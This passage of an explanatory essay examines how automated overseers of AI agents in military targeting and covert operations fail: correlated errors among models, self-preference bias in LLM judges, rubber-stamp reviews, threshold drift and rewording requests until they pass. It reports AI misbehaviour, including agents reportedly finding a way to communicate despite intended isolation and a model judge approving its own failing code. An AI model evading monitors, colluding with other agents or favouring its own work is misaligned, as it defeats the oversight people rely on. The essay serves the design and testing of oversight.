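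### Computers, suppliers and updates

An overseer that runs on the same computers as the agents depends on the same administrators and stops working in the same power cut. Anyone who breaks into those computers may be able to change both systems. Running the overseer on separate machines reduces these risks if the separation holds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI intended to keep its agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. An agency should therefore test whether its agents can reach the overseer, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

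Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An agency that wants two different models should therefore require each supplier, by contract, to disclose which base model it started from and where the training data came from. The agency should also compare the models' errors, whatever the suppliers disclose.

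Models with no apparent connection can also make correlated errors, so they may be poor substitutes for independent models. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

Adding more suppliers soon stops helping. If n checkers have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this number of independent checkers:

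n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, which is probably much less reliable than a commander would expect nine unanimous approvals to be.

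Updates can also make two systems fail together. Suppose a supplier retrains a base model each month, and one version becomes worse at recognising ambulances. If the planner and the overseer both run on that model, both get worse at the same time. They continue to agree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the problem. The agency could update the planner first and keep the overseer on the old version for a few weeks, so that new disagreements between them would show what had changed. During that time, however, the overseer would lack the new version's improvements and possibly its security fixes.

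Whoever can instruct both systems has similar power. If headquarters sends them both a broader definition of "fighter", the overseer will check only whether the planner applied that definition correctly. The outside body should therefore write the overseer's definitions itself, based on the law. To enforce its control of the settings, it could hold the key used to sign updates and new instructions, and the overseer's software would install only those with a valid signature.

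### When a model reviews its own work

One might hope that a model would be unusually good at finding its own mistakes. Most of the recent evidence suggests the opposite.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three places. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the questions used for this comparison. Hiding the author's identity is therefore unlikely to make an overseer impartial.

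The panel as a whole also favoured longer answers, ranking an answer twice as long 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it. If several overseers shared this preference, they could all overrate a long justification for a strike.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with those of human doctors, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven were wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this doubt in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in that experiment, at 97 per cent.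 But they were concentrated on its own work, where an agency using it as both agent and overseer would most need it to be right. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was much smaller and was statistically clear for only two of the twelve models.

The bias can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No model judged its own answers. After the researchers corrected for answer quality, a judge from the same family gave a model's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Familiarity seems to explain part of this effect. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and when the researchers allowed for this, the effect shrank by 61 per cent.

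Other tests have found weaker bias towards a judge's own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no sign of it. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. The size of the bias depends on the models and the task, so an agency can't correct for it by subtracting a figure from a medical or coding test.

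An overseer's judgement can also depend on how the agency presents an action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as safer when they had just taken it than when they saw the same action in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. The agency can easily remove this bias by sending each action to the overseer in a fresh session, but a fresh copy of the model still doesn't recognise the candidate's nickname.

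### From exam questions to secret operations

None of these experiments involved real strike requests or covert messages. Most used questions with known correct answers. The question of whether an attack is proportionate has no such answer, and the information in a secret file may be unlike anything in the models' training data.

The correlation could be higher in secret work. Commercial models from different suppliers would all lack the same classified facts, and an enemy who disguised a military convoy as an aid convoy would be trying to fool every observer. The correlation could also be lower, because planning an attack and reviewing the plan are different tasks, and a model might recognise a mistake in a finished plan that it would have made when writing one. The experiments are good evidence that an agency should not assume independence, but weak evidence for the value of r it should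 use.

An agency could estimate r from its own records. Suppose it gives two checkers 200 old requests that lawyers have since judged unlawful, and each misses 20. If the errors are independent, about two requests should appear on both lists of misses. At a correlation of 0.5, about 11 should. A small legal team could do this comparison, though finding 200 suitable requests might be difficult. The sample would also omit requests that nobody recognised as unlawful.

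An average can also hide a dangerous cluster of errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated among a few judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Two checkers that rarely fail together might still both approve every attack on a vehicle with a red crescent on its roof, so the legal team should look at which requests the checkers missed as well as how many.

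### What separation costs

A weaker overseer can sometimes add more protection than a stronger one if it makes different mistakes. When two checkers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Hossain and colleagues also tested small open-weight models, which were right only about 66 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. Suppose an agency already has a leading model that misses 8 per cent of unlawful requests, and treats the measured error rates as miss rates:

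| Added checker | Misses on its own | Correlation with the leading model | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% |

On its own, the small model misses more than four times as many unlawful requests as the other leading model, yet the pair that includes it lets fewer through. But if it were as error-prone on lawful requests as on unlawful ones, it would wrongly refuse 340 in every 1,000, compared with 80 for the other model. No command would tolerate that many wrongful refusals for long. A weak checker would be more useful if its objections sent requests to a lawyer instead of blocking them, although the lawyer would then have many requests to review.

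Taking a majority vote among several checkers doesn't reliably solve the problem. On the 400 pairs, a panel of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed panel of six leading and five small models. On the safety dataset the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent for the three leading models. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models reduced the bias towards a model's own work but did not eliminate it, and that including good judges mattered more than including different model families. An agency should therefore look for a checker that is both reasonably accurate and demonstrably different, though it may not find one.

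Secrecy makes it harder to find an independent model. Few suppliers are cleared for secret work, which requires vetted staff and computers that the government has approved for classified data. An agency might have only two or three models to choose from, and the model whose errors are most independent of the agents' errors might belong to a company without clearance. Open-weight models partly solve this problem because the agency or the oversight body can run them on its own classified network without involving the developer. However, whoever runs them needs staff to maintain them, and their errors may resemble the agents' errors if the agents' supplier built on the same model.

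Separate information is also hard to get and risky to share. A second informant or surveillance drone may not exist, and giving the overseer more sources increases the harm from a leak. The outside body could instead buy commercial satellite images for a random one in twenty strikes and compare them with the agency's account. This wouldn't catch errors in the other nineteen, but it would give an estimate of how often the files were wrong about things visible from above. Satellite images wouldn't help with a covert influence campaign, where the fact in doubt is usually someone's identity or purpose.

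Simple rules are the easiest way to add checks whose errors differ from a language model's. A program that compares coordinates with a list of hospitals can't misread a sentence or favor text written by related models, as a language model can. It fails when the list is out of date, which has little to do with why a language model fails, unless the model relies on the same list.

Human errors are probably more independent of one another than model errors. Kohli calculated that the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, the comparison favors the humans because the correct answer was whichever one most annotators chose, so any mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct.

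Human reviewers can read only a sample of messages, and may miss many unlawful ones. Suppose two automated checkers approve 10,000 messages, of which 55 are unlawful, and a person reads 200 chosen at random. The chance that none of the 200 is unlawful is about one in three. Reading 1,000 would almost certainly turn up at least one, but at three minutes each that would take 50 hours. As with the AI recruiter's notes, the reviewer should decide about each message before seeing the software's result.

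## How to tell a real check from a formality

An overseer can be legally and technically independent and still never stop anything. A review is a formality if it would not stop or change an action that ought to be stopped. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what the reviewer would have done with a request that broke the rules. Suppose a military lawyer reads sixty strike requests in a month, all of them lawful, and approves them all. She has made no mistakes, but her approvals don't show whether she would have refused an unlawful request.

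A review can be a real check on one kind of fault and a formality for another. For example, a lawyer might always notice that an operation's authority has expired but never notice that someone has understated the expected civilian deaths. A single miss doesn't prove that a review is a formality, since good reviewers miss things too. The useful figure is how often the review would stop each kind of fault.

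A review can also affect actions that are never submitted for it. For example, officers may drop a planned strike because they expect the lawyer to refuse it.

### Why approval rates do not settle it

Approval rates are the figures that oversight bodies publish most readily, and critics often cite a high one as proof of rubber-stamping. But suppose an agency prepares 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unlawful:

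| Reviewer | Unlawful requests submitted | Approval rate | Unlawful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 98% | 0 |
| Refuses 2% at random | 20 | 98% | About 20 |
| Approves everything | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Perfect, but the agency repairs its unlawful requests first | 0 | 100% | 0 |

An approval rate alone can't distinguish a real check from a formality. If an agency drafts 20 bad requests, a reviewer who refuses exactly those 20 has the same approval rate as one who refuses 20 at random. If the agency's own lawyers fix the 20 requests before review, the first reviewer has the same rate as one who signs everything. A low approval rate isn't reassuring either, because the reviewer may be refusing lawful requests.

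### The surveillance court's figures

Some of the best public statistics on the approval of secret operations come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its judges decide whether the US government may wiretap or search people it suspects of acting for a foreign power, and they usually hear only from the government.

In its annual letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave two sets of figures for 2025. In the first, the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified the orders in 8. The second set counts applications as the government first proposed them, and includes those that sought only a physical search. Of these 257 proposals, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. One could therefore describe the same year as having a 100 per cent approval rate or as one in which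 the court changed or refused 39 per cent of proposals.

The difference comes from how the court works. The government normally has to send in a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, calls the government with questions and writes an analysis for the judge, who then indicates their likely decision. The government can add information, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop it, so the final applications are mostly those that have survived this process.

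In 2013, critics of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court were citing its approval rate of over 99 per cent. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in letters to the Senate that the rate covered only final applications (Walton, 2013). Over three months that year, the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters, though he admitted that deciding what counted as substantial could be "a judgment call". He also pointed out that judges had turned down only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, a lower refusal rate than his own court's. Near-total approval is therefore normal for wiretaps, but the ordinary courts could be too lenient as well.

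Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, replied in a CIO article that the 24.4 per cent figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of resistance the court had offered. The definitions in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' report for 2024 support him. A modification can be a corrected description of a target, a shorter period of surveillance or an extra duty to report back. The count excludes cases in which the court's questions led the government to add facts to its application but not to change the proposed order. It therefore includes some fairly small changes and omits some of the court's most useful work.

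Comparing years doesn't help much either. For wiretaps and searches, the court changed or refused about 26 per cent of proposals in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent them worse applications. To tell which, we would need to know how many applications deserved refusal, and neither set of figures includes that.

### The Carter Page applications

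In October 2016 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved an FBI application to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and it renewed the order three times in 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general later told the Senate that he had found 7 significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last (Horowitz, 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

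The claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election rested entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that raised serious doubts about those reports. The investigators did not pass it on to the Justice Department's lawyers, so all three renewals omitted it. None of the four applications mentioned that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

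The court was the last of several checks. In August 2016 the FBI's lawyers thought the evidence against Page was a "close call", so the bureau held off on the wiretap until Steele's reports arrived in September. FBI rules also required agents to verify every factual statement before an application went to court. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found that the agents and supervisors who did this skipped basic steps and appeared not to know some of them. It also found that senior Justice Department officials then approved the applications without seeing important evidence that weakened them.

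The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) records that the Justice Department itself concluded the evidence had been insufficient for at least the last two applications. The order gives the inspector general much of the credit for exposing the errors.

Horowitz declined to speculate whether accurate applications would have led to a different outcome. The judges might well have refused to renew the wiretap if they had known about the doubts over Steele's reports. But they approved all four applications, and even a reviewer who would refuse an honest application can be unable to stop a misleading one. The judges could question only the government, whose lawyers depended on the investigators who had left out information. The inspector general's team found the errors by going through more than a million documents and holding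 over 170 interviews, which a judge on duty for a week could never do.

One case doesn't give an error rate, so Horowitz's office then examined other applications. In March 2020 it reported apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 it had reviewed, although the Justice Department later judged almost all of the errors immaterial. On this evidence, the court seems to be a real check on excessive requests but a weak one on factual errors. An automated overseer that takes the casualty estimate from the command's own form would have the same weakness.

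### The French explanation

France's surveillance overseer, the CNCTR, attributed its low number of negative opinions to the intelligence services' good understanding of the law, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023). Since a 2021 reform, a negative opinion blocks the requested surveillance unless the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, decides otherwise. The services therefore have a strong reason to learn what the CNCTR will accept.

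It is plausible that reviewers issue few negative opinions because the services have learned the rules, but reviewers who missed most faults would also issue few. If the services have learned the rules, refusals should have been more common when the rules were new, and should rise again when the services start using an unfamiliar technique. If the reviewers are missing faults, an inspector who compared a sample of approved requests with the original evidence should find some.

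### Twenty seconds per target

Military reviewers may have much less time than judges. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found about 10 per cent wrong.

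The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its procedures require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. It said that in later stages officers corroborate the intelligence and legal advisers review the attack.

Both accounts could be partly right, since one describes the rules and the other describes how some officers behaved under pressure. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would do much to settle the matter, but none are public.

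If Abraham's sources are right, the 20-second check could catch a woman wrongly listed as a target, but no other kind of error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and 20 of those belong to women. The check would remove the 20 women and approve the 80 men, including a teacher who shares a militant's name. Twenty seconds is enough to compare coordinates with a map, but nobody can read a surveillance file in that time. A long review doesn't prove much either, because an officer can leave a file open for an hour and then approve it unread.

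### Why people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that this bias leads officers to act on recommendations they have not verified, and that the speed of AI targeting support systems can reduce human control to pressing a button. Her article is a legal and policy argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

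Experiments give the argument some support but also complicate it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael C. Horowitz (a political scientist, not the inspector general of the same name) and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, in some cases from an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so trained officers might behave differently. But an agency should at least check whether a short course on AI makes its reviewers more careful or just more trusting.

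In September 2026 witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, that human approval was poor evidence of human control. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, in testimony that Military Times covered. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. The witnesses offered expert opinion and examples but no measured failure rates.

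Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked the commission to what extent the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon may have become less able to do so. In May its inspector general reported that funding had ended for a platform that manages data on civilian harm.

A strike on the first day of the war with Iran shows what outsiders would need to know to tell a real check from a formality. A Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been part of the same compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. It had its own website, so a reviewer who looked up the building could probably have discovered that it was a school. Any review that took place either didn't include this step or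 didn't act on the result. Military investigators think American forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by the time of the hearing. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether the Maven targeting platform helped to select the school. There is still no public evidence that AI contributed to the mistake, and a person working from an old map could have made the same one.

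### How an automated overseer becomes a formality

An overseer that starts out as a real check can lose its value without anyone deciding to weaken it, because most of the pressure on it is to approve strikes. Commanders complain when it wrongly refuses a strike, but when it wrongly approves one, there may be nobody at the agency to object, and the people harmed have no way to complain to it.

Suppose an overseer gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and refuses anything above 60. In the first quarter, commanders complain about 50 refusals with scores between 60 and 65. A review finds that 45 of the 50 were lawful, so the agency raises the threshold to 65. The same thing happens in each of the next three quarters, and by the end of the year the threshold is 80. If each five-point band contains 50 requests a quarter, 5 of them unlawful, the overseer now approves 20 unlawful requests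 a quarter that it used to refuse. Good evidence supported each increase. To catch this, the agency would have had to examine the unlawful approvals as carefully as it examined the complaints.

Staff also learn how to word a request so that it passes. They may do this quite innocently, since a refusal naturally prompts someone to explain the case better. But repeated attempts help bad requests as well as good ones. If an unlawful request has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in n attempts is

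1 − 0.9ⁿ

After five attempts, the chance is 41 per cent, and after ten it is 65 per cent. It would be higher if staff worked out from each refusal which words to avoid. The overseer should therefore link each new version to the earlier ones and show them all to a human reviewer. Similarly, the surveillance court keeps its lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes for the next judge to use when the government seeks to renew an order. This helps catch recycled arguments, but it can't reveal new facts the government has left out.

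An overseer with good judgement is useless if reviewers ignore its alarms, as they might after thousands of false ones like those in the audit of a million database queries. The agency could check for this in its own records. If reviewers took ten minutes to close an alarm in January but fifteen seconds in June, and the alarms haven't become simpler, they have probably stopped reading them.

The least obvious danger is that people relax because the machine has already approved a request. Take a lawyer who catches 80 per cent of unlawful requests when she works alone. The agency adds an overseer that catches 90 per cent, and she reviews whatever it approves:

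| Arrangement | Overseer catches | Lawyer catches of the rest | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | n/a | 80% | 80% |
| Overseer and an alert lawyer | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| Overseer and a trusting lawyer | 90% | 20% | 92% |
| Weakened overseer and a trusting lawyer | 50% | 20% | 60% |

Even if the lawyer becomes careless, adding the overseer still raises the share of unlawful requests caught from 80 to 92 per cent. But if complaints then weaken the overseer until it catches only half of them, the two together catch fewer than the lawyer originally did alone. The 98 per cent figure for the alert pair assumes that the lawyer spots the requests the overseer misses as easily as any others. It would be lower if the two tend to miss the same requests.

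### A passing score that failed

One response to these problems is to score how good an operation's oversight is. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, an October preprint, propose a score for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. It combines five ratings from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

U is how well the state understands the weapon, P is how well it can predict what the weapon will do, O is its ability to override the weapon in real time, T is the time it has to intervene, and A is whether someone can audit the weapon's actions afterwards. The pass mark depends on the target most likely to be civilian. It is 0.875 if that target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, and 0.98 if it is certainly civilian.

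Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real cyber operations, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. All of them failed, scoring between 0.19 and 0.66 against a pass mark of 0.875. The only system that passed, with a score of 0.91, was a hypothetical network defence tool with a legal review, complete logs and a kill switch.

Three instances of a language model then scored the same cases without seeing the original scores, each working separately from written criteria and short case descriptions. They gave the imaginary system between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed too. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't replace a panel of human experts. Since the three raters shared a model, their close agreement doesn't show that 0.81 is closer to the truth than 0.91.

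The result does show that the imaginary system's pass was fragile. Taking 0.035 off each of its five ratings would bring it down to the pass mark, and raters could easily differ by that much over what counts as a good audit. The finding that the eleven real operations fail is much more robust, because the model scored them even lower than the researchers did.

A single total also hides the weakness that matters most here. A weapon rated 0.60 for override and perfect on everything else would score 0.88 and pass, even though its operators might be unable to stop it. Nayak and colleagues therefore also recommend checking each rating separately. Even then, the kill switch's rating is based on records, and the only way to be sure the switch works is to use it.

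### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a deliberately unlawful or faulty request that testers submit to see whether a reviewer catches it. Airport security uses the same method, which can reveal failures that a count of stopped passengers would miss. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

The arithmetic is simple. If a reviewer misses unlawful requests at a rate of p, the chance of catching all n independent tests is

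(1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 1 per cent of unlawful requests has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent, of catching 300 out of 300. A perfect score on 300 tests therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Smaller tests and imperfect scores support weaker claims:

| Seeded requests | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
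| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even a 1 per cent miss rate matters in a war. If a command submitted 20 unlawful strike requests a day, as in the earlier example, the overseer would approve about one every five days.

The tests also have to be independent. Testers might write ten forged requests and make thirty copies of each, changing only the names and dates. If the overseer treats all copies of a request alike, the testers have effectively run only ten tests, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is probably below 26 per cent.

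A test result applies only to cases like those tested. Testing the overseer with three hundred requests to bomb hospitals would not show whether it notices when an agency splits one large strike into two. Testers also tend to write only the faults they can think of, so they should borrow from real failures that courts and inspectors have uncovered. The Page case suggests testing with a renewal request that omits a source's doubts, which are recorded elsewhere in the agency's files. If the overseer can't see those files, it will fail, and the agency will learn that the problem is lack of access.

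An overseer that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only unlawful requests, so testers also need to include lawful ones that look just as suspicious at first glance, such as a request to attack a warehouse that used to be a clinic. Testers also have to make the test requests hard to distinguish from real ones. A human reviewer might notice that forged files never contain spelling mistakes, and an AI overseer might pick up subtler unintended signs.

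Testing a strike overseer with forged requests is riskier than planting test items in airport bags, because a forged request that is approved could kill someone. The forged requests should go through the normal review, but the testers need a block after the review that stops each request before any order reaches a unit, and they should test that block first. Someone outside the operating agency should hold the list of forged requests, because the agency could use it to warn its reviewers. The testers should write new requests for each major update to the overseer, since developers may tune the software to catch old ones.

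Frequent tests may keep human reviewers alert as well as measure their performance. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent. An officer who sees an unlawful request twice a year is in a similar position to people looking for the rarer objects. Planting a faulty request among every twenty would make faults less rare, but reviewing the planted requests would take time that the officer could use for real ones.

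### Refusals, changes and overrides

Seeded tests can't cover everything, so an outside panel should also review real decisions. It could take 20 refusals and 20 randomly chosen approvals and judge all 40 without seeing the overseer's verdicts. Suppose the panel would have refused 18 of the 20 requests that the overseer refused, an upheld rate of 90 per cent. If it would also have refused 9 of the 20 that the overseer approved, the overseer is letting many bad requests through, and an agency that published only the upheld rate would mislead readers even though the figure was accurate.

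The panel should also ask what changed after a refusal. If a command moves a strike to 3 a.m. because the market next door will be empty, the review has probably saved lives. If it replaces "block of flats" with "command facility" and still attacks at noon, only the paperwork has changed. Counting both as modifications would repeat the weakness in the surveillance court's figures. The agency should record changes to the target, time, weapon or audience separately from changes to the wording.

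Keeping first drafts would help reveal requests that staff repair or abandon before submitting them. If the drafts contain many faults and the submissions contain few, officers are probably taking the review seriously, and a high approval rate is a good sign. Officers might start writing their first drafts elsewhere once they know someone is reading them, so inspectors should occasionally ask to see how a plan developed.

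Overrides, in which an authorised person goes ahead despite a refusal, deserve the same scrutiny. A month without any could mean that commanders respect the overseer, or that it never objects to anything they care about. The reasons given for overrides are more useful than the number of overrides, provided someone checks them. If 40 overrides in a month all cite "operational urgency", and the mission logs show that 30 of the strikes took place more than a day after the override, then at least 30 of the explanations need further review.

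## Who has the last word when the overseer refuses

Nobody can override an automated overseer unless the rules allow it. The rules could give the overseer one of three powers. If it can only advise, it warns the commander, who may still proceed. If it can block an action but be overridden, the action stops until a named person signs a decision to proceed. If it has a binding veto, nobody in the operating agency can proceed after a refusal.

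### Advice, override and veto

Suppose a drone finds a crew setting up rockets in an orchard, and the command wants to strike before the crew fires at a nearby town. The overseer objects because its map shows a farmhouse 60 metres from the crew.

| Power | In an emergency | If communications fail | If the overseer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The commander can strike at once | The commander never sees the warning | The commander can ignore it |
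| Block with override | The strike waits for a signature | The strike waits unless someone on the spot can sign | The named person can correct the mistake, with some delay |
| Binding veto | The strike does not happen | The strike does not happen, unless the rules treat silence as consent | A lawful strike may come too late |

An overseer that can only advise does the least damage when it is wrong. If it warns about a farmhouse that the commander knows burned down last year, he can still strike on time. But a commander in a hurry can ignore a correct warning just as easily. The warning leaves a record, so an auditor can later ask him why he went ahead.

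The value of a block that can be overridden depends on who can approve the override. If the commander who requested the strike can also override the refusal, the block adds little more than a pause. An officer outside the operation would be harder to persuade but has to be reachable at any hour, so the rules should name deputies and specify who takes over if the link to headquarters fails. Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires an official who refuses a request to explain why, whereas an override rule requires an explanation from the person who wants to go ahead.

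A binding veto protects best against an unlawful strike, but it is the worst arrangement when the overseer is wrong, because someone has to correct the map and resubmit the request, and by then the crew may have fired. People also remain part of the decision under a binding veto, since whoever controls the overseer's settings has the last word.

For most strikes, a block that only someone outside the operation can override seems the best of the three. A binding veto makes sense for a few limits where the right response to a refusal is always to ask for permission. If the authority for an operation ran out on Friday, for example, the command should get it renewed.

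### Failing closed and failing open

Sometimes the overseer doesn't answer because its server has crashed, an enemy has jammed the link, or it has too many requests to process. A system fails closed if it then blocks the action, and fails open if it lets the action go ahead.

Defensive interception is the strongest case for failing open. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator normally confirms the target but has very little time to do so. If a mortar round will land in 15 seconds and the overseer needs 20 seconds to restart, a system that fails closed cannot fire in time to stop it.

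Let D be the number of deaths to expect from waiting, p the chance that the overseer would rightly have refused, and H the number of deaths that its refusal would have prevented. Acting without an answer is the safer choice if

D > p × H

Suppose the mortar round has a one in five chance of killing a soldier, so D is 0.2. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the object is an aircraft with 100 people on board, p × H is 0.01, and the gun should fire. For a planned strike on a warehouse, if 2 per cent of such requests are unlawful and an unlawful strike would kill eight civilians, p × H is 0.16. Waiting two hours for the server to restart might do almost no harm, so the strike should wait.

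A planned covert operation should usually fail closed too. If the overseer's network goes down the night before an influence campaign starts, the agency can normally publish a day later. If it publishes unchecked and a post exposes the state's role, it can't undo the exposure. Some operations can't wait, such as getting an informant out of the country tonight. A named person should be able to approve those cases, because a system that failed open to help the informant would also release the influence campaign.

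If the overseer fails open, allowing attacks to proceed while it is down, an officer who expects a refusal can unplug it. If it fails closed, blocking attacks while it is down, an enemy can stop them by jamming it. The outside body should therefore compare the times of outages with the times of operations, and require a good explanation if, for example, three outages in a year each came an hour before a controversial strike.

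Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, accept that failing closed may be safer, but warn that it leaves a military stuck if it has no fallback. A sensible fallback would be a simple program on the commander's own computer that checks the place, the time and the list of protected sites. It couldn't read the whole file as a language model can, but it would keep working when the link to headquarters failed.

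Some weapons already fail closed in a limited way. The Israeli-made Harpy flies over an area looking for enemy radars and dives on any it recognises. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the manufacturer's claim that the Harpy automatically aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

### Can a machine's approval authorise force?

The argument against machine approval is that it cannot authorise force, because the law requires human judgement about whether an attack is lawful and a machine cannot be held accountable for a decision.

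The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a leading defender of the first premise. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The ICRC infers that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. It adds that people who use an autonomous weapon must decide this before activating it.

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that a blanket ban on delegating legal assessments "cannot be sustained". He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether a kind of target is lawful, and identifying the particular object the weapon is about to hit. The person who launches a Harpy can decide in advance that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but can't identify the particular radar because the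 weapon hasn't found it yet. If the law reserved all four tasks for people, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do.

Sari also argues from the wording of the protocol, which doesn't expressly reserve verification for people. In the French version, the phrase about those who plan or decide isn't limited to human beings. The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Sari argues that a weapon follows this rule if it holds its fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level, although the rule may seem to require a human mind.

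This is a strong argument against the ICRC's position as a whole, but it doesn't prove that the law allows delegation, because one could resolve the inconsistency by accepting that weapons that select their own targets are unlawful.

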